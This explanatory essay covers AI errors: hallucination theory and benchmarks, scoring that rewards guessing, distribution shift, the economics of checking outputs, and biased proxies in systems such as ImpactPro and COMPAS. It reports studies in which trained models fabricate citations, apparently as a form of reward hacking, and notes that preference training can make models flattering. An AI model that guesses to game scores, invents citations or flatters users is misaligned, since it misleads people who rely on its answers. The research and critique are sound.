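None of this proves that a finished product must hallucinate. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theorem doesn't rule out such a program, because the program would be badly calibrated as a model of text.

### Tests and extensions of the theory

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) first linked once-seen facts to hallucination. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested this link by training very simple models on 10,000 film facts and varying how often each fact was repeated. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. The researchers then deliberately made simple models and larger language models less calibrated by repeating as little as 5% of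 the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The experiments support the theory in a controlled setting, but not its exact numbers, which varied with the model and the data.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and that more data alone can't prevent this. But the framework defines truth in a peculiar way. If the training data comes from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

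It also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that this assumption would make discovery essentially impossible for any learning algorithm. The assumption doesn't hold in science, where existing knowledge makes some new ideas much more plausible than others. In their revised theory, a model whose ideas have a 50% chance of being true makes one discovery per hallucination, and a model whose ideas have a 20% chance makes one for every four hallucinations. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that training data with more facts that appeared only once led to more discoveries. So the facts that cause hallucination also seem to help models find new things. If the proposals are easy to check, as formal proofs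 are for a computer, four false ideas for each true one may be an acceptable rate.

### Why guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train models further to be helpful and truthful, which reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination remains too common because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined score answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining.

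Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 95% chance of answering each of 60 questions correctly and a 25% chance on each of the other 40. The table shows its expected results if it always answers and if it abstains on the 40 hard questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 67 | 33 | 0 | 67 | −32 |
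| Abstains when unsure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

Under ordinary scoring, the model with eleven times as many errors ranks higher, but a penalty for errors can reverse this. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining earns none and an error loses *L* points, then answering with confidence *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Setting *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*) makes this positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2.) Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student would.

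In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried this with four leading models from late 2025 and 4,326 factual questions. They used a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with Gemini 3 Pro's falling from 0.71 to 0.61. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised every score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

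Guessing certainly maximises this kind of score, but whether such scores keep real models guessing is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after the later stages of training, using 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations made fabrication much worse in the fully trained models, but generally not in the pretrained ones. This fits the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where the incentive was strongest, and it did not. The models may also have been following an instruction to supply citations. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven".

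Better scoring may not be enough. Wei Xing, a university lecturer writing on ScienceAlert, argues that users want confident answers to everything and that estimating certainty takes more computing than guessing. Companies would then have commercial reasons to keep their models guessing even if tests stopped rewarding it. Kalai and colleagues also concede that people rarely tell a model how sure it should be before it answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards for stating confidence made models less accurate than training for accuracy alone, mainly on harder questions.

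The theory convincingly explains why unusual facts are risky and why a test should distinguish an error from an admission of ignorance. It is much less informative about how often a current model hallucinates, especially one that can search the web.

### When conditions change

Butler and colleagues distinguish several kinds of distribution shift, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes only the mix of inputs changes. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients, while the chance that a patient with given symptoms and test results is ill stays the same. Suppose a system is right on 98% of common cases and 60% of rare ones. If 2% of cases are rare, its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 60%, or about 97%. If rare cases grow to 30%, its accuracy falls to 0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 60%, or about 87%. The error rate rises from about 3% to 13%, even though the system is as accurate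 as before on each kind of case.

This is hard to see in an ordinary test. Only 20 of 1,000 test cases would be rare, and 12 correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy on rare cases of about 40% to 80%. Overall accuracy would be 96.8% at the low end of that range and 97.6% at the high end, but after the shift it would be 81% or 93%. A buyer who expects more rare cases should therefore ask for a test that includes many more of them and reports their results separately.

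In other cases the base rate changes, but the condition looks the same in those who have it. This changes positive predictive value, as shown earlier, and worsens calibration. Suppose a program correctly gives a patient a 30% risk in a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease. In a clinic where only 5% have it, the same score corresponds to a risk of about 8%. A simple correction is to multiply the odds by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones, but it works only if someone knows the new base rate and the disease looks the same in both places.

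Changes in the relation between input and outcome are the hardest to detect. Suppose a new treatment cuts the risk of death for patients with certain symptoms from 40% to 10%. A program trained on old records will still predict 40%. Only new outcomes can reveal the error, because the incoming patients look the same as before. A change of definition can have a similar effect. When doctors revised the criteria for sepsis, they changed which patients counted as having it, so some labels in older records were no longer correct.

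Measurements can also change while the patients and diseases stay the same. Butler and colleagues imagine a sepsis program that fails at a second hospital. Engineers first assume that the patients are different and reweight the training data to match. This doesn't help, because the hospital uses different monitoring equipment and the measurements need to be recalibrated. The engineers could make this mistake because shifts with different causes can look the same in the data. Butler and colleagues add that in healthcare several things usually change at once, so correcting for one kind of shift may not be enough. The calculations above show what each change would do by itself, but not how large the changes are in real hospitals or offices.

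### When checking pays

Whether to check a machine's output depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. Let *e* be the chance of an error, *H* the harm if nobody catches it, and *C* the cost of a check. A check that catches every error in time to prevent the harm saves *e* × *H* on average, so it is worth doing when *e* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *e* is greater than *C*/*H*.

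Suppose a small firm uses a language model to summarise contracts. Checking a summary costs £40 in staff time, an uncaught error costs £2,000 on average, and 5% of the summaries contain an error. An unchecked summary therefore has an expected cost of £100, so the check is worthwhile. It would no longer be worthwhile if the error rate fell below 2%.

The firm can do better if it knows which summaries are risky. Suppose that out of every 100 summaries, 80 have a 1% chance of an error and 20 have a 21% chance, which still averages 5%. Checking none has an expected cost of £10,000, checking all costs £4,000, and checking only the 20 risky ones costs £2,400, including the expected cost of errors in the other 80. Good calibration is therefore valuable even when it doesn't make any answer more accurate.

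The assumption that checks catch every error is doubtful when people read fluent text, because the students in the experiments described earlier readily accepted wrong answers. If a check catches a share *d* of errors, checking is worthwhile when *e* × *d* × *H* is greater than *C*. This compares checking only with not checking, but sometimes it would be better not to use the machine at all. The table gives the expected cost per summary if writing one by hand costs £150 in staff time and people make errors in 1% of the summaries they write.

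| | Error costs £2,000 | Error costs £20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Use the machine's summary unchecked | £100 | £1,000 |
| Check it and catch every error | £40 | £40 |
| Check it and catch 60% of errors | £80 | £440 |
| Write the summary by hand | £170 | £350 |

The machine is the better choice at either price if checks are perfect, but with realistic checks the firm should write the summary by hand when an error is very expensive. Tasks that are easy to check mostly avoid this problem. If a computer can test a formal proof almost perfectly for a few pence, it makes sense to test every proof, however often the model is wrong.

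The rule leaves out some important factors, such as harm to people other than the decision-maker and errors so severe that an average means little. It also requires an estimate of *e*, which the firm can get only by checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below the 2% break-even point, the firm would need to check about 150 randomly chosen summaries and find no errors.

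## The human choices inside a score

The firm that checks its contract summaries can recognise an error by reading the contract. An employer that wants to predict which applicants will work well has no such document to check against, because it must first decide what good work is and how to record it. Critics of predictive systems argue that scores look objective largely because the people who use them never see these decisions. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, write that basing decisions on predictions "seems to remove politics from policymaking". In their view, the political choices remain, but developers make them earlier and out of sight.

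### From a goal to a number

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how one predictive system was built. One of the two researchers worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American company. A subsidiary, which the paper calls CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp hoped to send better leads so that the dealers would keep paying for the service.

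The staff first had to agree on what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether a particular dealer would finance the purchase. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too little data to train a model. They turned to credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. Market research and industry lore suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the staff defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500.

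That threshold was also convenient because CarCorp's partners reported credit scores in overlapping ranges, such as 451–500 and 476–525, and with a single cut-off the data scientist didn't have to reconcile most of them. CarCorp had credit scores for only about 10% of its leads, and nearly everyone in its files had already had trouble borrowing. Within the range that straddled 500, the models did little better than chance, and the company eventually halted the project.

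If the models had worked, CarCorp would also have had to decide which errors mattered more. It could send a dealer someone who can't get a loan, which would annoy the dealer, or withhold someone the dealer would have financed, who might then not get a car. The dealers were CarCorp's paying customers and would see only the first kind of error, so the company had a commercial reason to give it more weight.

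Nobody at CarCorp seems to have acted in bad faith, and most of the steps were sensible responses to missing data. But any accuracy figure for the finished system would have measured how well it predicted whether a credit score was above 500, which is different from whether a lead was good.

This way of working seems to be fairly ordinary. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a target, the quantity that a model learns to predict. "Bricolage" is a French word for making do with whatever is at hand. The data scientists wanted a target that measured the right thing, but they also wanted one that a model could predict well, that was simple, that would work in other places and that did not require expensive new data. When a target fell short, they used one of five strategies:

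- copying a target from an earlier project
- combining several outcomes into one
- swapping one outcome for another
- using a cheap outcome in place of an expensive one, and comparing the two where they had both
- adjusting the definition after looking at individual cases.

One researcher wanted to predict complications of diabetes. Heart problems proved hard to predict, so the researcher switched to kidney function, which was closely related to measurements already in the model. Another data scientist measured students' "work ethic" as the gap between their actual grades and the grades their test scores predicted.

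Guerdan and colleagues found that data scientists were often flexible about whether a target measured the right thing but strict about how well a model predicted it. One went ahead with a project only if the model's AUROC reached 0.7. If developers keep only the targets that are easy to predict, a high accuracy figure may partly reflect that choice. The study had fifteen participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, so it can't show how often this happens. Some participants were more careful. One had a model that predicted coeliac disease well, but abandoned it after realising that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill.

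The choice of training records can change a model's predictions even when everyone agrees on what it should predict. Höltgen and Williamson (2024), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, trained pairs of models to predict income from US census data, one on records from 2017 and the other on records from 2014 to 2017. The two models were about equally accurate on data from 2018, but their predictions differed by at least 10% for around one person in ten. If a lender used such a model, whether some applicants near the threshold got a loan would depend on which years of records it was trained on, and comparing accuracy would not settle which years to use.

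Ordinary testing does not reveal a bad proxy, because the test cases usually carry the same kind of label as the training cases. Suppose 20% of people in each of two districts commit an offence, but the police arrest half of the offenders in one district and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates will be 10% and 5%. A model trained on the arrest records will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and new arrest records will seem to confirm it.

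### Health spending in place of health need

A well-documented case of a misleading proxy comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to decide who should get them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software, which did not use race as an input, automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3%. It referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

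Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

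The cause was the software's target, which was the cost of a patient's care the following year. It predicted this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found the scores well calibrated for both races.

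The researchers then trained new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the target. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. However, the patients selected by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. Whether that is a drawback depends on whether the programme is meant to save money or to treat the sickest people.

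Doctors' review did little to correct the problem. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, as Becker's Hospital Review reported. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, this excess fell by 84%. The original study did not name the product, but Wang and colleagues identify it as Optum's ImpactPro, and their 2023 list of systems in use still gives the product's target as healthcare costs. The hospital's figures are more than a decade old, so they show the effect a bad proxy can have but not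 how any current product performs.

### COMPAS and the arithmetic of fairness

Even with a good target, developers have to decide how to distribute errors across different groups. A dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, made this problem famous. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from a Florida county. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 48% of white defendants as lower risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

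Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its ratings meant much the same thing for both races, since the police rearrested roughly six in ten of the defendants rated higher-risk in each group. Both sides had their numbers right, and in 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published a mathematical identity that shows why the two findings can both be true.

Let *b* be a group's base rate and *v* the positive predictive value. Let *m* be the miss rate, the share of true cases that the system fails to flag, and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of non-cases that it flags. In a group of *N* people, the system correctly flags *Nb*(1 − *m*). For every correct flag there are (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones, so it wrongly flags *Nb*(1 − *m*)(1 − *v*)/*v*. Dividing by the number of non-cases, *N*(1 − *b*), gives:

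*f* = [*b*/(1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *v*)/*v*] × (1 − *m*)

Suppose two groups have the same *v* and *m*. The second and third factors are then equal, but the first is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so that group must have a higher false-positive rate. The only exception is a system with no false alarms, for which *v* is 1 and *f* is zero in both groups. The table shows the effect for two groups of 1,000 people, with a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.3 in each.

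| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| True cases | 500 | 300 |
| True cases flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Non-cases | 500 | 700 |
| Non-cases flagged | 233 | 140 |
| False-positive rate | 47% | 20% |

A designer could lower group A's false-positive rate to 20%, but only by making the groups unequal on another measure. If the miss rates stay equal, 78% of the flags in group A will be correct, compared with 60% in group B. If the flags stay equally reliable, the system will miss 70% of the true cases in group A, compared with 30% in group B. Collecting more data can't show which of these options is fairest.

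The identity shows that Northpointe could not have equalised everything, but it doesn't justify the particular gap that ProPublica found. The rearrest rates in ProPublica's data were about 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With the positive predictive value and miss rate in the table, those base rates would give false-positive rates of about 49% and 30%. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS missed a larger share of the white defendants who went on to be rearrested. The identity also takes the base rates as given. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from using rearrest as a proxy for reoffending, not from behaviour.

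Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the debate over error rates has crowded out more important questions. Jailing people for crimes they might commit would be controversial even if COMPAS had shown no racial disparity. The level of risk that justifies jail is controversial too. In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues simulated using predictions in bail decisions. One version cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, and another cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Choosing between them means weighing safety against liberty. Narayanan describes a survey that tried to weigh the two by asking people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. People thought jail so bad that, by the researchers' calculations, no existing risk score could identify defendants dangerous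 enough to justify detention. The survey made the trade-off explicit, though hypothetical choices are weak evidence of what liberty is worth.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues extend these criticisms to all predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes software that applies a benefit office's written rules or learns to mark essays by copying human markers. Developers of predictive optimization typically promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues argue that it fails to deliver any of the three, and that people should therefore regard any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

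The researchers found 47 possible examples in 387 news articles, academic papers, reports, and descriptions of data-science competitions and datasets. From these they chose eight consequential systems that were still in use, including COMPAS, ImpactPro, a hiring platform and a tool for screening reports of child abuse. According to their summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, they also read more than 100 papers on the failings of such systems and settled on seven criticisms.

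| Criticism | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A college correctly predicts that a student will drop out, but the student is moving to another city, so extra tutoring is no help |
| The target differs from the real goal | Courts care about crime, but the data record arrests |
| The training data don't match the cases in use | In some places that use one pretrial risk score, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data |
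| People's futures are hard to predict | In one study, COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice |
| Technical fixes can't remove unequal performance | Groups with different base rates can't have equal error rates and equally reliable flags |
| People can't effectively contest decisions | Dutch authorities using an algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data |
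| People adapt their behaviour to the measure | A proposed score for allocating donor kidneys would have given an advantage to patients whose kidneys failed young |

Wang and colleagues found some evidence for all seven criticisms in all eight systems. However, they rated the evidence as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, where it came from a similar system or from their own analysis. They plausibly attribute this partly to companies' secrecy. They drew the criticisms from past controversies and chose high-stakes systems. Their table is good evidence that these problems are widespread, but it doesn't show how often predictive systems do worse than the procedures they replace.

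The first criticism is probably the most important, because it would apply even to a perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that some policy decisions need only a prediction, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a weather forecast. Wang and colleagues reply that they have not come across a real example. This seems too strong, because knowledge of what an intervention does can come from elsewhere. For example, if trials have shown that a drug cuts everyone's risk of a heart attack by a quarter, it lowers a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 4% risk by only one, so a risk score is a good guide to who should get the drug first. For tutoring, bail and child protection, there is often no such knowledge.

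Putting the burden of proof on developers makes most sense when a decision is serious and people can't go elsewhere, as with pretrial detention. Wang and colleagues accept that an algorithm for targeting holiday advertisements needs much less justification. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they argue that predictive optimization fails on its own terms, and they drop their earlier draft's description of it as "presumptively illegitimate". The alternatives they suggest include written priority rules, simple formulas that staff can work out by hand, and lotteries among applicants who meet a minimum standard. A lottery is a good option when nobody can predict who will succeed, because it doesn't depend on a prediction.

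### Similar choices in language models

Developers of language models make similar choices, although a language model may have no single target as easy to criticise as healthcare costs. They decide which websites, books and languages to include in the training data, and which text to leave out. To filter out "toxic" text, for example, they need a definition of toxicity. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses toxicity as an example of something that nobody can observe directly, so human labels have to stand in for it. A filter trained on those labels removes text that resembles what a particular group of people found offensive.

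Developers then often ask people to compare pairs of answers, and train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Both orders are defensible, but they would produce different models. Developers now also use AI models to grade answers against written principles, which gives more influence to whoever writes the principles.

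Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a nearly fixed habit. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a tactful answer to a blunt one, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. A standard form of this training multiplies the model's odds of giving the tactful answer by 1.5 to the power 1/*β*, where the developer chooses *β* to limit how far the model moves from its starting point. If *β* is 0.1 and the model was at first equally likely to give either answer, the odds become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. The model will then be tactful about 98% of the time, although 40% of raters preferred bluntness. If raters like flattery as much as the participants in the sycophancy experiments did, the same process will make a model more flattering.

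Developers also influence what a model does when a question is incomplete. If someone asks for the legal drinking age without naming a country, the model can answer 21, which is right in the United States and wrong in most other places, or it can ask where the person lives. Asking is safer for people outside the United States but slower for Americans. When developers decide how sure a model should be before it answers, they have to weigh the possible errors, just as they would when setting the threshold for a medical alert.

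### Human judgement as the alternative

The best reply to all this is that human judgement also embeds values, usually less visibly. A judge who detains a defendant has weighed liberty against safety without stating how much weight each received, and an interviewer has an unstated idea of what makes a good employee. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein add that if an algorithm's builders record the target, inputs and training procedure they chose, an investigator can change one choice at a time and measure how much each contributes to a gap between groups. The part of the gap that these choices don't explain reflects differences between the groups in the outcome itself.

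Obermeyer, Mullainathan and colleagues did part of this when they changed the target and held everything else constant. They couldn't have done the same with the hospital's doctors, who would have remembered their first assessments and couldn't simply have switched to a different idea of medical need. Machines are also easy to test with altered cases. Narayanan describes how journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses job applicants from videos. Adding a bookshelf to the background of a video, or glasses to the applicant's face, raised the score considerably. Bookshelves may well sway human interviewers too, but finding out would take a much larger experiment.

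This advantage depends on access to the system. Obermeyer and colleagues had the software's inputs, outputs and target, which they stress is unusual because most widely used algorithms are proprietary. Narayanan knows of no company selling AI hiring tools that has let independent auditors test whether its products predict job performance, although many advertise audits for bias. Access also reveals less about a language model, because the relevant choices are spread over vast amounts of text and many thousands of ratings.

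A score isn't neutral just because a machine calculated it. The human choices hidden in it also explain how a system can pass an accuracy test and still fail at its purpose. But the presence of human choices alone is not a reason to distrust a system. A blood-pressure reading depends on choices about equipment and units, and doctors chose the level that counts as high, yet the reading is still good evidence about a patient.

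The same argument would also rule out the alternatives. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the categories that American housing agencies use to decide who gets help with rent. These mix ideas about who deserves help with a preference for local people and concern for health, and nobody has formally specified what the mixture is meant to achieve. Chouldechova's identity applies to people too, so a judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk faces the same conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable labels. To show that a machine is the worse choice, a critic has to show that its target, records or threshold are worse than those of the people or rules it would replace.

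Inspecting the algorithm may not be enough even for that comparison. When Kentucky introduced a risk score for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black ones. According to research that Narayanan quotes, the score was no more racially biased than the judges' own discretion. But after its introduction, judges in mostly white rural counties increased their leniency more than judges in racially mixed cities did.

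## Laboratory tests of language models and agents

Comparing an AI system with the people or rules it would replace requires measuring how often it makes mistakes. Most such measurements of language models and agents come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers, given to many models under the same conditions. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, found that almost all leading developers publish their models' scores on tests of capability, such as mathematics and coding. They publish far fewer scores on tests of factuality, fairness or security, so much of the useful evidence on errors comes from outsiders.

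### A test of what models know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best-known tests of factual knowledge. It is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences and mathematics. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and filtered out those that were ambiguous or too easy. The questions were meant to have short, exact answers that only an expert would know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong.

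Models take the test without documents, web search or any other tool, so it measures only what they retained from training. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model marks the answers. The main result is a net score:

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Partly correct answers and abstentions score zero. An error loses one point, so by the earlier calculation a guess is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. A model that abstained from every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 models in the first round of results, because only three scored above zero.

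In that round, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions, and Grok 4 to about 39%. Grok 4's net score was therefore close to zero and GPT-5's was about −10, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. A single net score, however, doesn't show how models differ by subject. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the article in which Artificial Analysis launched the test, reports that Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science, so a law firm and a hospital might reasonably have chosen different models.

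Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the company removed "saturated" questions, which models had come to answer too easily for the results to be informative. Most models score lower on the new version, although they have not become worse. The company also checked whether models do better on the questions it has made public than on the secret ones, as they should if developers had trained them on the public questions. Across 86 models, scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

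### Three ways to count the same errors

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on the revised test, 67 at its maximum effort setting. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The model answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, and it abstains or gives a partly correct answer on the remaining 9%.

Those 12 errors are 12% of all the questions and about 13% of the questions Fable attempted. But Artificial Analysis defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. There were 21 such questions, so Fable's hallucination rate is about 57%.

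The table compares Anthropic's Fable with two older models from the same company. The older models' figures come from the original set of questions.

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per 100 questions | 16 | 36 | 79 |
| Wrong answers per 100 questions | 22 | 31 | 12 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 58% | 46% | 13% |
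| Hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it | 26% | 48% | 57% |

The last two rows rank the models in opposite orders. Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of any model in the first round, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Fable has the highest hallucination rate of the three but is by far the most likely to be right when it answers. The orders differ because the hallucination rate is based only on questions the model doesn't know the answer to, and measures how often it guesses on them. As a model learns more, there are fewer of these questions, so the rate can rise even while the number of errors falls.

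Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the third row. The fourth may matter more to someone designing a system that should pass hard questions to a person or a search engine, because it shows how often the model will fail to signal that it needs help. Even the third row overstates the risk in everyday use, since most questions people ask are easier than those in the test.

A hallucination rate is easy to misread without its definition. The opening summary of Stanford HAI's chapter on responsible AI gives rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. The 94% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it answered 94% wrongly instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct answer. The summary paragraph doesn't explain this before moving on to accuracy figures from an unrelated benchmark, so a reader could conclude that 94% of the model's answers were false.

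Google's Gemini 4 Carbon abstains much more readily than Fable but answers fewer questions correctly. Its hallucination rate at its medium setting is 4%, the lowest that Artificial Analysis lists, so it gets fewer than 5 questions in 100 wrong, whatever its accuracy. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable at different settings. Carbon's net score therefore can't be above 64, which means that it answers at most about two-thirds of the questions correctly.

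The better choice depends on how bad an error is. Suppose Carbon answers 50% of the questions correctly, which would mean about 2% wrong. If each right answer scores one point and each error loses *L* points, Fable scores 79 − 12*L* and Carbon 50 − 2*L* per 100 questions, so Carbon scores higher when *L* is greater than 2.9. A student revising for a quiz would be better off with Fable, and a pharmacist checking doses with Carbon. However, a low hallucination rate is not evidence that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the next lowest rate after Google's models, at 8%.

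### A year of progress, and the effect of search

Scores have risen quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in the November 2025 paper, at 4.8. Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year after the test began, the best score was 67, and the highest accuracy had risen from 39% to 79%. The true improvement is probably larger, because the revised test omits the easiest questions. Claims about how often language models hallucinate are therefore likely to be out of date if they rely on figures from 2025.

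Many people use models that can search the web, but AA-Omniscience forbids search, so it can't show how much search reduces errors. Jackson and colleagues argue that stored knowledge still matters, because a model needs to interpret a question correctly before it can look up the answer. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a model that is asked about "MCP", a standard for connecting models to other software, and searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol".

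The company Vectara runs a benchmark that counts how often models add false information when they summarise news articles. In the results that Stanford HAI reproduces, the 15 best models did so in 1.8% to 5.4% of summaries. This suggests that giving a model a good source prevents most inventions but not all. The benchmark doesn't measure searching, which can also return a document that is wrong, out of date or irrelevant. A model that summarises a wrong document perfectly will still give a wrong answer.

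### When the user states an opinion

Benchmark questions usually don't include the asker's opinion, but real users often mention what they think the answer is. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark that tests whether models can distinguish a fact from someone's belief about it. Some of its questions have the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" If *p* is the false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, the right answer is still yes, because the user has just said they believe it.

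Stanford HAI reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about a user's belief was 98.2% when the belief was true and 64.4% when it was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. Models were much more accurate when somebody else held the false belief. The newer models in the study averaged 95% on those questions, compared with 62.6% on the user's own false beliefs.

A model that answers "no" because the user's belief is false gets no credit, so these figures don't show that models accept whatever a user believes, though they are often read that way. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, for example, describes the models as failing to correct false beliefs, but they weren't asked to correct them. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) is more accurate in describing a failure to acknowledge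 a user's incorrect beliefs. That failure is nearly the opposite of excessive agreement, but it is a real weakness in, for example, a program that records what patients think is wrong with them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are also both old models by now.

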